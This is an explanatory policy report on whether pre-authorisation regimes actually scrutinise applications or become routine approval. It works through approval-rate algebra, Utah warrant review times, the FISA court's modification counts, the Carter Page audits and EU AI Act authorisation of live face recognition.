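# Does pre-authorisation of dangerous AI activities tighten oversight or become routine approval?

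## What pre-authorisation is, and what an approval rate can show

Pre-authorisation is a rule that an activity may not begin until a body other than the applicant has approved it. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search a house. Governments now apply, or are considering applying, this rule to some uses of artificial intelligence (AI): face recognition by police, driverless cars, AI medical devices, the release of the most capable models, and tests that draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Reviewers in many older pre-authorisation systems approve nearly everything they receive, and people who study those systems disagree about what the high approval rates show.

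The permission may be a licence, which authorises an actor; a permit, which authorises an activity; a warrant, which authorises a single search or act of surveillance; or a clearance, which authorises a product. Statutes use the words more loosely. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text) counts permits, certificates, registrations and even statutory exemptions as a "license". Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, therefore define a permit by its function, using six elements: a statute delegates the power, an administrative agency holds it, the agency has discretion, courts can review the decision, the agency must give affirmative approval, and the approval allows something that the statute would otherwise forbid. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted nearly the same wording in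 a 2015 recommendation. A warrant lacks one element because a court issues it, but the applicant must still wait for approval before acting.

### Notification, audit and liability

If the regulator makes no decision, an activity that needs pre-authorisation stays forbidden. Under notification, such as the "notice-of-intent" systems Biber and Ruhl describe, an operator tells the agency what it plans and goes ahead unless the agency moves to halt it. Silent approval lies between the two, because the operator must apply, but an unanswered application counts as approved after a deadline. US drug law began with something close to silent approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts that a 1938 act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and that Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962.

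Some proposals for AI move towards pre-authorisation in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first tell the government about large training runs they have planned. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and they might eventually need a regulator's approval, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already do. Only the last of these stages is pre-authorisation. Likewise, the US government's review of frontier models before release in 2026 is pre-authorisation only if developers need the government's approval to go ahead.

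An audit examines something that has already happened. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply this point to the outside evaluators whom AI companies have promised to let into their buildings. They argue that an evaluator who may look and publish but cannot stop anything is an auditor, and that "an audit arrives after the training run". Liability comes later still, when a court makes the company pay for harm that has occurred. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care but still lets it decide whether to start. That protection is weak where the damage is irreversible or larger than the company could pay.

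### The steps of a review

Most schemes share a sequence: trigger, application, review, decision, conditions, monitoring and, if something goes wrong, revocation. *Certified Safe* describes this sequence for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability then available, and bases it on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer must apply if it plans to train a model with computation above some large threshold. The application describes the model, gives a timeline, estimates how the model's capabilities will progress, and provides evidence of security measures. If the regulator is satisfied, it authorises training. During the monitored training run, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. The experiments are then run and the results checked. Approval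 comes with a document that sets the legal conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

Revocation is the withdrawal or suspension of an approval already given. The *Administrative Procedure Act* includes both revocation and later changes to conditions in licensing. A single product may go through the sequence more than once. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that in aviation, approval of a design is separate from approval to manufacture copies of it.

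The trigger for pre-authorisation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it determines how many files the reviewer receives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about thresholds for third-party audits, which can stimulate demand for rigorous work or encourage auditors to "churn out" poor audits.

Agencies also choose how closely to examine each case. Biber and Ruhl contrast specific permits, for which the agency studies one applicant's plans in detail, with general permits, for which it studies a category of activity once and lets anyone who fits the category proceed. They recommend general permits where the risk of harm is low and instances are much alike, and specific permits where risk and variation are both high. So routine approval (approval that would have been given almost whatever the application said) is not always a fault, because the regulator may have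 already studied the whole category. It is a problem when an activity is dangerous and variable enough to need a specific review, but the agency grants a specific permit with scrutiny closer to that of a general one.

### What supporters and critics claim

Supporters of pre-authorisation hold that it stops or improves dangerous projects before they can do damage, and drug regulation is their standard example. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The 1938 act that followed required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. A generation later Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, rejected the application for thalidomide, which researchers later found to cause birth defects. *Certified Safe*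 adds that developers know far more about their products than the public or the government does, and that needing approval gives them a strong reason to disclose what they know.

Critics answer that review becomes routine and then makes whatever passes through it look legitimate. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on institutional theory, which describes organisations that adopt procedures to gain legitimacy without changing what they do, so a committee may exist and influence nothing. An undercover investigation of the boards that approve research on human subjects in the United States showed how easily the appearance of approval can be obtained. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, invented a review board with a mailbox for an office and registered it online with the federal health department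 (HHS). The department had no duty to verify the registration and did not do so. The investigators advertised the board as "HHS approved" and promised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a protocol for trials involving invasive surgery.

Both sides can cite aviation. *Certified Safe* credits certification with US commercial aviation's record of two deaths between 2010 and 2024. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator had allowed Boeing to check its own aircraft, and two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both crashes happened outside the United States, so the US figure does not include them.

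Biber and Ruhl also point out that the costs of applying are largely fixed, so they burden small firms most, while incumbents that have been through the process once find renewal easy. A review could therefore keep competitors out even if it stopped nothing dangerous.

Much of this dispute depends on how often the reviewer catches a bad application. A review that hardly ever does so wastes time and money. If patients, investors or the public trust the approval, it may also leave them worse off than no review at all, because they relax precautions they would otherwise have taken.

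### What the approval rate measures

People usually settle such arguments in public by citing the approval rate, which is the share of decided applications that are approved, with or without changes. Judges in Utah approve about 98% of the warrant applications they receive. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on requests from intelligence agencies, refused eleven of the 33,900 requests it received between 1979 and 2012, according to Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* That is an approval rate of 99.97%. Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, describes the two usual readings. Critics take the near-absence of refusals as proof of a rubber stamp, while people who have worked in the process take it as proof that the government prepares its requests carefully. Lin suspects that neither reading is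 entirely true.

A little algebra shows why the rate cannot decide between them. Call an application bad if a competent reviewer who knew all the facts would refuse it as it stands. Let *b* be the share of applications that are bad, *d* the chance that the reviewer refuses a bad one, and *f* the chance that the reviewer refuses a good one. Refusals of bad applications then make up *b·d* of the total and refusals of good ones (1 − *b*)·*f*. Everything else passes:

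approval rate = 1 − [*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*]

The public, though, cares about a different quantity, the share of approved projects that are bad:

bad share of approvals = *b*·(1 − *d*) ÷ approval rate

Two systems can have almost the same approval rate even though one lets through more than a hundred times as many bad projects. Suppose a strict reviewer receives 1,000 applications from careful applicants, and 20 are bad. The reviewer refuses 18 of the bad applications and wrongly refuses about ten good ones, so about 972 pass, including two bad ones. Now suppose a lax reviewer receives 1,000 applications from careless applicants, and 300 are bad. This reviewer refuses 15 of the bad applications and seven good ones, so 978 pass, including 285 bad ones.

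| Reviewer and applicants | *b* | *d* | *f* | Approval rate | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer, careful applicants | 2% | 90% | 1% | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Lax reviewer, careless applicants | 30% | 5% | 1% | 97.8% | 29% |
| Strict reviewer, careless applicants | 30% | 90% | 1% | 72.3% | 4.1% |
| Lax reviewer, careful applicants | 2% | 5% | 1% | 98.9% | 1.9% |

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to approval rates in general. A high rate rules out a strict reviewer facing many bad applications, because that reviewer would approve far fewer. It doesn't show whether few bad applications arrive or few of them get caught. Similarly, a rate might climb from 72% to 97% because applicants learned what the reviewer wants, or because the reviewer stopped checking. The rate also isn't weighted by the damage at stake, so Kelsey's rejection of thalidomide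 counts the same as any other refusal.

Clarke attributes the surveillance court's approval rate to selection. Applications take time and put reputations at risk, and government lawyers who appear before the same court year after year know what it will accept. The court's staff also tell them how the judge is leaning before an application is final. Lawyers can then repair or drop a doubtful request, so the close cases that would normally produce refusals never reach a formal ruling. If he is right, similar one-sided proceedings should have similar approval rates, and they do. Courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 wiretap requests in ordinary criminal investigations between 1968 and 2012. These rates are consistent with Clarke's account but don't prove it, because all of these courts might be lax, an objection he concedes is credible.

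The formula also treats *b* and *d* as the same for every applicant. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a regulator who can veto a product but knows less about it than the firm does. When firms experiment only briefly before submission, the model predicts more wrongful approvals among large firms, for which experiments are cheaper, and more wrongful refusals among small ones. When firms experiment for a long time, it predicts the reverse. An overall approval rate could hide both kinds of error.

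### The deterrence effect

Review can have a deterrence effect, where applicants who expect it decide not to file bad applications or fix them before filing. In the formula, *b* falls when applicants believe that *d* is high.

Suppose a bad project is worth *G* to its sponsor if approved, and the reviewer catches and refuses bad applications with probability *d*. The sponsor loses *c* by applying and a further *R* in reputation and delay if refused. Applying is then worthwhile only if (1 − *d*)·*G* is greater than *c* + *d·R*, or equivalently if *d* is below (*G* − *c*) ÷ (*G* + *R*). With *G* at 10, *R* at 5 and *c* at 1, the cut-off is 60%, so the sponsor would apply to a reviewer who catches 5% of bad applications but not to one who catches 90%. Sponsors act on the *d* they expect, so a reviewer with a strict reputation could grow lax for some time before the applications got worse.

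The deterrent effect of review is hard to observe because an application that was never made leaves no record. The best chance comes when a government removes review from part of a field and researchers can study what happens there. One example is US merger law, which requires companies above a size threshold to notify the antitrust authorities and wait before they close a deal. This falls short of pre-authorisation, but the logic of deterrence is the same. In 2001 Congress raised the threshold from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero while mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the rise to firms' response to the lighter scrutiny.

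The finding shows that review had been holding deals back, but not that the deals were bad. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) stresses this limit, and Wollmann acknowledges it. Burdensome review also deters good applications. Wollmann does have evidence of harm in one industry. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, he reports that exempt mergers between US dialysis providers almost completely avoided enforcement and worsened care, as measured by hospitalisation and mortality.

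Reviewers can also mistake avoidance for deterrence. Sponsors may go ahead without applying, or may change a project until it falls below the trigger. Either would lower *b* among the applications received without reducing the danger.

### Better measures of scrutiny

The approval rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer. Judging one also requires evidence on how often applications are modified or withdrawn, how long each review takes, how much reviewers differ, the results of planted test applications and later audits of approved files, and any harm after approval.

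The modification rate is the share of applications that the reviewer approved only after requiring changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider a similar figure, the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, the most informative about control. They put less weight on the number of refusals, writing that "a count of stops is not a score". Wollmann (2018) notes in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* that most mergers the US authorities challenge are restructured rather than abandoned. A count of blocked mergers therefore misses most of what the authorities do.

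The share of requests recorded as modified depends heavily on when counting starts. Lin cites an official total of 34 modifications in 1,588 requests to the surveillance court in 2013, about 2%. The court's own count for three months of that year, which included changes made after its staff raised questions, put substantive changes at 24.4%. Swift (2026) reported in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* that a former chief judge of the court was still defending it on this ground in March 2026. Withdrawals can also be undercounted, because an applicant who gives up after a discouraging phone call may never enter the statistics. And a change can be trivial, so someone has to read a sample of them.

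Time per review is easier to collect. Very short times indicate poor scrutiny, since a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a 200-page file cannot have examined it closely. Long times are less informative. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a review can be "long and inadequate, or short and excellent".

Differences between reviewers are better evidence about *d*. If similar applications are assigned to reviewers at random, *b* is roughly the same for all of them, so a wide spread in how often they refuse or change applications must come from the reviewers. The comparison does not show which reviewers are right.

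A planted application can show whether reviewers catch a bad proposal, because the tester knows that it is bad. The GAO investigators wrote a protocol for a fictitious surgical device, gave its researcher false credentials, and sent it to three real review boards. One voted unanimously to approve it after minor edits, recording in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". It had also accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, which a search of a public database would have exposed. The other two asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. An employee of one called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators had picked boards that required little paperwork, and three boards are too few to estimate how often bad protocols are approved. Still, the test showed a difference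 between reviewers that no approval rate would have revealed. According to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, Coast IRB, the board that approved the protocol, soon announced that it would close.

Later audits of files can recover the missing terms of the formula if the auditor samples refusals as well as approvals. In the strict example, the auditor would find that 0.2% of all applications were bad and approved, and 1.8% were bad and refused. Adding these gives *b*, 2%, and dividing 1.8% by 2% gives *d*, 90%. But an auditor who sees only the papers the first reviewer saw will share that reviewer's blind spots. For example, neither would notice a forged medical licence without checking it against the register.

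Pre-authorisation exists to prevent harm after approval, but that harm is the slowest and noisiest of these measures. Serious accidents are rare, may come years after the decision, and can follow from a sound decision as well as a careless one. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have an inquiry examine whether the reviewers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They warn that reviewers judged on outcomes alone come to resemble a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients.

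## Judicial warrants in Utah and in the US surveillance court

Judges in Utah and judges of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court both rule on requests that officials make in private to search or to listen in. The person affected does not know about the request and cannot object, and the judge decides from the official's written application. Both groups of judges approve nearly all the requests they decide, but their records show that they do very different amounts of work before approving. The records also show a shared weakness, which is that the applicant supplies nearly all the facts.

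### Three minutes in Utah

An American police officer who wants a search warrant writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts. A judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime. Utah officers and judges do this on a computer system called e-Warrants. The officer picks a template, fills in the fields and sometimes asks a prosecutor to review the draft. The judge on call receives an alert, opens the file, and either refuses with a reason or signs a warrant that the system has mostly filled in from the officer's text. The system records to the second when the judge first opens the file and when the judge decides.

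de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used those logs to study 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. Leaving aside applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% in the end. One persistent officer submitted the same warrant seventeen times.

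The median refusal took almost seven minutes, and the median approval just under three. Refusals might be expected to be faster, since a judge can refuse as soon as one required element is missing but has to find all of them before approving. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges open a file expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal.

The computer system probably did not cause this haste. A 1985 study observed 84 warrant proceedings in person and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

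### Did the judges read the applications?

The researchers could not observe the judges reading, so they compared the length of each approved affidavit with how long the judge took to approve it. The average adult reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute, and lawyers probably read legal documents faster, so the researchers tried speeds of 350, 450, 550 and 650 words a minute. The fastest is about the speed at which people can scan a page for a particular word. A judge who approved a 1,300-word affidavit in one minute, for example, would have read only half of it at 650 words a minute. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed, or did not finish, at least half of the affidavits they approved.

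The length of a warrant also had surprisingly little to do with how long its review took. The correlation between word count and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, in a regression that held the judge and other features of the warrant constant, every 600 words were associated with roughly one extra minute of review.

Judges who saw early results offered several innocent explanations for the quick approvals, and the researchers tested them one at a time. Drink-driving warrants, which ask for a blood sample, follow a standard form and are urgent because alcohol leaves the blood. Excluding them raised the median approval time only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Officers investigating a group often file near-identical affidavits for each suspect, and a judge could fairly review the later ones faster. Yet excluding near-copies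 shortened the median by about eleven seconds. A judge might also check only the corrected part of a resubmitted application, but excluding resubmissions lengthened the median by three seconds.

The remaining explanation is that judges skip the standard wording and the officer's account of his own qualifications, and go straight to the facts. This explanation is stronger than the paper suggests. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, but the median factual portion, as isolated by a language model, had only 465. Reading 979 words in 2 minutes 50 seconds requires about 345 words a minute, while reading 465 requires about 165, which is a careful pace. This comparison is rough because it sets one median against another, and many individual approvals were still too fast for anyone to have read the facts. But the typical review is compatible with a judge who read the facts and skipped the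 rest.

The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the researchers found 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within sixty seconds. The median approval took 43 seconds and the median factual section was 438 words long, so a judge would have had to read more than 600 words a minute, not counting the time needed to click through and issue the warrant. These affidavits were about as long as the others and no more repetitive.

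### Mistakes that passed

To see whether speed led to errors, the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved applications. As they had expected, most were sound but a few were faulty. One judge allowed police to take DNA from two people after officers found a stolen gun under a car seat, though the affidavit did not explain what the DNA would prove. Another authorised a search of everyone living in a house when the evidence pointed to one internet subscriber.

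They then read 40 of the one-minute warrants. One judge had taken 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time raid, based on an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument. Another had taken 39 seconds to sign a warrant that gave no name or address and let police seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". As written, it covered anybody's phone of that description. The mistake was probably harmless, but only because the police could be trusted not to exploit it, and a warrant is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

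These readings show that bad applications get through, but not how many. The researchers give no error rate for their sample, and they could not read any refused applications because the state agencies they asked do not keep them for long. The Utah data are therefore not enough to estimate *b* in the earlier formula, the share of applications that are bad, or *d*, the chance that a judge refuses a bad one. Utah could make a proper audit possible by keeping the refused affidavits.

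Differences between judges offer a partial substitute. Some judges approve nearly every warrant, while others in the same district approve less than 80%. In one district, the slowest judge's median review takes nine or ten times as long as the fastest judge's. This variation shows that not every judge signs whatever arrives, but it suggests that some come close. Judges with law degrees approved warrants less often than those without. The researchers were surprised to find that former prosecutors also approved them less often.

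However, Utah does not assign applications to judges at random. Judges take turns on shifts of a week to a month, and several officers told the researchers that they had held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. This makes the comparison between judges less reliable. It also weakens the deterrent effect, because officers who can wait for the most lenient judge don't have to worry about how strict the average judge is.

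De Figueiredo and colleagues blame working conditions more than the judges. A judge on warrant duty also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, often late at night, and Utah has about half as many judges per person as the US overall. American courts also rarely correct mistakes later. They may admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on it in good faith, so a careless approval can keep a bad search from being reviewed.

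### The Utah judiciary's objections

KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reported the judiciary's reply in April. The judiciary said that it had raised problems with the method and inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make the corrections it suggested. It also said its own data showed that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

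An average of 12 minutes is compatible with the study's finding that half of all reviews took three minutes or less. If a judge opens a file, goes to dinner and decides two hours later, the average rises but the median hardly changes. The study's own average is about nine minutes without seventeen extreme cases and almost 23 minutes with them.

The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess, since the statement that KSL NewsRadio quotes does not identify the errors. The study discusses one possible error. Some judges reported that the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers found no evidence of this, but they admit that their copy of the data would probably not have revealed it. The clock also keeps running while a judge with an open file does something else,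 which makes some recorded times too long. The judiciary could settle most of this disagreement by publishing the full distribution of its review times.

### How an application reaches the surveillance court

The surveillance court has eleven judges. Its procedure is much slower than Utah's, and its rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling.

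In a 2013 letter to Senator Patrick Leahy, Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, explained what happens next. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the proposal, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge may be satisfied, ask for more information or changes, or call a hearing. The government then revises the proposal, drops it, or signs and files a final application. Clarke argues that doubtful requests disappear during this exchange, before the formal ruling.

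The surveillance court's judges also have a lighter workload. In 2025 the court received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches, about 23 for each judge. Utah's judges averaged about 100 a year each, without a staff lawyer to read the file first.

### Two counts of the same year

Since 2015 Congress has required an annual count of the outcomes of these requests, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The report for 2025 covers 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches. The court granted 157 orders as proposed, modified 82, and denied 15 applications in part and three in full.

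The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) includes these figures in its report to Congress, alongside a quite different count. The department counts only final, signed applications, after the government has made the changes the court wanted. Of the 254 applications it counts, 250 asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250 and modified eight of them. The modified share for 2025 is 32% or 3%, depending on the count, a gap much like the one Lin described for 2013. The totals differ by three, the number of outright refusals, which suggests that the government abandoned those requests before signing them.

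The courts' count is the better measure of scrutiny because it includes the stage at which the review takes place. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a case as modified if the court adds a reporting duty, alters the description of a target, shortens the surveillance, or rewrites the minimisation procedures, which limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans. It does not count a case as modified if the court's questions lead the government to add facts to its application but the order itself stays the same, so the figures miss some of the court's influence. They also give a small new reporting duty the same weight as a much shorter surveillance period.

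In 2024, the court decided 307 applications for surveillance or searches and modified 64 of them, or 21%. Judge James Boasberg, who once presided over the court, has put the modified share at about 20%, which is close to the 2024 figure but below the 2025 one.

| Outcome | Utah, 2017–2020 | Surveillance court, 2024 | Surveillance court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved as first submitted | 93.1% | 74.3% | 61.1% |
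| Approved after changes, or in part | 5.0% | 25.7% | 37.7% |
| Refused | 1.9% | 0% | 1.2% |

The two systems refuse requests at similar rates, but the shares they approve unchanged are very different. Utah's figures slightly overstate its share because they don't count corrections that judges made to the wording themselves before signing. That probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since the researchers often found warrants that repeated the officer's text, including its mistakes.

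It is unclear why modifications rose between 2024 and 2025. The court may have become stricter, or the applications may have become worse.

### Certifications and outside lawyers

The surveillance court also approves certifications, which are broader than warrants. Under Section 702 of the surveillance statute, the government may target foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. Instead, it submits a certification covering a category of intelligence, and its procedures for choosing targets, protecting information about Americans and searching the collected data. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, this is closer to a general permit than a specific one, so a mistake by the court affects many people.

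Published rulings show that the court sometimes refuses the government outright. One of two published refusals from early 2025 is dated 20 February. Seven weeks later, on 9 April, the court approved a certification for intelligence on the drug trade, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026). When an approval follows a refusal in this way, the important question for judging the court is what the government changed in between.

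The court also hears opposing arguments most often when it reviews certifications. Normally only the government appears, but the court can appoint an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"), an outside lawyer who may argue against the government's position. The court must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate, and it may appoint one in any other case. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to Section 702 certifications and changes to their procedures, unless an appointment would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay.

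The courts made seven amicus appointments in 2024, involving five lawyers, and never invoked the exceptions. The government could avoid an amicus's arguments by dropping or rewriting a request after hearing that the court was considering appointing one, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which reports such cases, recorded none that year. ODNI notes that in a certification case decided in March 2025, the court asked amici to assess how the government's reading of the law in its drug-trade certification would affect its planned procedures.

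An amicus can tell the judge that the government has misread a statute, but is less able to check whether the government has described a suspect truthfully. The court's worst known failures have involved untruthful descriptions of suspects.

### What the Inspector General found in the files

In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported on the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The court had approved an application in October 2016 and three renewals in 2017. The Inspector General found at least 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

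The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had given that agency information about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI had also overstated the record of Christopher Steele, the former British intelligence officer whose reports supplied part of the evidence. The renewals left out that Steele's main source had contradicted some of what Steele wrote. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to state that Page was not a source, and later pleaded guilty to a crime for doing so. The Inspector General found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had caused the FBI to seek the surveillance.

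The Inspector General then audited ordinary applications, because the one notorious case might have been exceptional. Since 2001 the FBI had required agents to keep a "Woods file" with a document to support each factual statement in an application. The auditors chose 29 applications from eight field offices, covering October 2014 to September 2019. In March 2020 they reported that the FBI could not find the Woods files for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst.

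The full audit followed in September 2021 and found more than 400 failures to follow the Woods procedure in the 29 applications. It also found that files were missing or incomplete for about 180 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had authorised between January 2015 and March 2020.

The Justice Department told the court that only a handful of these errors were material and that none invalidated an order. Many were small discrepancies, such as a wrong date. The sample is also too small to estimate the error rate precisely, though errors in all 25 files leave little doubt that they were common. But the audit was a weak test for the most dangerous kind of error. Comparing a statement with its supporting document can show that the statement is wrong, but it will not reveal a fact that the agent knew and left out of both, as happened in Page's case.

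### A close reader with one source

The surveillance court's staff reviewed applications more carefully than some Utah judges appear to have done. They read the applications, asked questions about them and had them changed. But they put their questions to the agency that had written the applications, and asking about doubtful passages does not reveal information the agency left out.

The formula for approval rates can be extended to show how much this matters. Suppose that only a share *v* of bad applications have a fault that is visible on paper, and that the reviewer catches visible faults with probability *q*. If the reviewer has no other source of information, the chance of refusing a bad application is

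*d* = *v* · *q*

Nobody has measured *v* for either court, but if it were 40%, a reviewer who catches 95% of visible faults would refuse only 38% of bad applications. Doubling the time spent on each file could then raise *d* by at most two percentage points. A second source of facts, such as a register the reviewer can search or an investigator who can inspect the applicant's records, raises *v* instead.

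The same limit applies to ordinary warrants. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a raid that a judge had authorised. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite reports that the judge signed five such warrants in twelve minutes, and they write that later investigations found perjury in the application. A slower reading might have exposed the thin case for entering without knocking, but it would have been much less likely to reveal the perjury.

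An applicant's fear of being caught can partly make up for the lack of a second source of information, but only if somebody checks the application afterwards. The person under surveillance usually never learns of it, so they cannot complain that the application was false. Before 2019, an agent who left out a fact that weakened the application had little reason to expect anyone to discover it.

### The reforms and their effect

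The court responded quickly to the report on Page, issuing orders on 17 December 2019 and 5 March 2020. The first required the government to explain how it would make FBI applications accurate. The second imposed further measures, such as barring officials under disciplinary or criminal review for their work on surveillance applications from preparing new ones. The Federation of American Scientists lists both orders in its collection of surveillance documents.

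The FBI announced more than 40 corrective steps, including forms with direct questions about information that weakens an agent's case. Justice Department lawyers, who already checked a sample of applications for accuracy, also began to look for important facts that agents had omitted. This search for omissions comes closest to addressing the failure in the Page case. But the department that files the applications still does the checking, and it checks only some of them.

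The 2024 change to the role of amici guarantees an opposing argument in most reviews of Section 702 certifications, where the court judges rules for a whole programme. But an ordinary application to wiretap one person usually raises no new point of law, so the duty to appoint an amicus does not apply, even if the application contains a false statement. An amicus who did take part would also normally start from the government's account of the facts.

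There is little evidence that these reforms have worked. The appointment figures show that the court uses amici, but not how often their arguments change a ruling. The higher modification rate in 2025 might reflect stricter judges, but it doesn't show whether agents now tell the court everything they should. A better test would be to repeat the Inspector General's audit on a random sample of applications filed since the reforms, and to give the auditors access to the FBI's wider case records so that they could count omissions as well as errors.

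## Authorisation of live face recognition and real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, police need approval from a court or another independent authority, similar to a search warrant, to identify people in a crowd using live face recognition. From December 2027 they will also need approval for some searches of recorded footage. Companies need approval to test certain AI systems on the public before selling them, but their applications may count as approved if they go unanswered.

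The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in policing, hiring and credit assessment. It also added bans on AI-generated sexual imagery to Article 5, which lists the Act's prohibited practices, but it did not change that article's rules on live identification, which have applied since February 2025.

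### Live identification by police

Article 5 generally prohibits police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. This means software that compares people's faces or other features with a database and identifies them without significant delay. The European Parliament supported a complete ban in June 2023, Biometric Update reports, but the deal negotiators reached that December allowed exceptions.

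Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the current text permits police to use live identification for three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find or identify a suspect in a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these exceptions as narrow.

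The exceptions to the ban on live face recognition apply only in member states that pass a law allowing them. That law sets out how police request approval and which of the Act's purposes and crimes qualify. Any member state may set stricter rules than the Act does.

Police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, and how people will supervise it. It covers the first use, and police may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. Since July 2026 they may also include relevant parts of the assessment that data protection law already requires. Article 27, which describes the fundamental rights assessment, does not apply to police systems until December 2027. But Article 5, which already applies, makes authorisation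 depend on the assessment, so police presumably need one now.

The reviewer must be a court or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. It may approve a request only if it is satisfied, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. The use must also be limited to the time, area and people strictly necessary. For example, police looking for a kidnapped child might justify scanning one railway station for an evening, but not every station in the country for a month. The reviewer must weigh the harm that could result from not using the system against the consequences for everyone it affects, including passers-by. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone.

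On paper this is a more demanding test than probable cause, because the reviewer must consider people whom nobody suspects. However, the reviewer still relies on evidence that the police select, which was also the main weakness of the US surveillance court. The police also write the impact assessment, so it doesn't solve this problem. They must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems, of each use. But the notification leaves out sensitive operational data, so neither regulator could easily tell whether the police had described a suspect truthfully.

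### Urgent use

In a justified emergency, police may start using the system and request authorisation afterwards, without undue delay and within 24 hours. They may also postpone registering the system, but not the impact assessment. The Act's preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*, limits the exception to cases where obtaining approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". Police could rarely show that where a judge on call can answer in minutes, as in Utah.

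The 24-hour limit applies only to the request for authorisation. Article 5 sets no deadline for the decision and does not require police to switch the system off while they wait. A scan of a football crowd could be over before a judge has read the file, which would make the review closer to an audit than to pre-authorisation.

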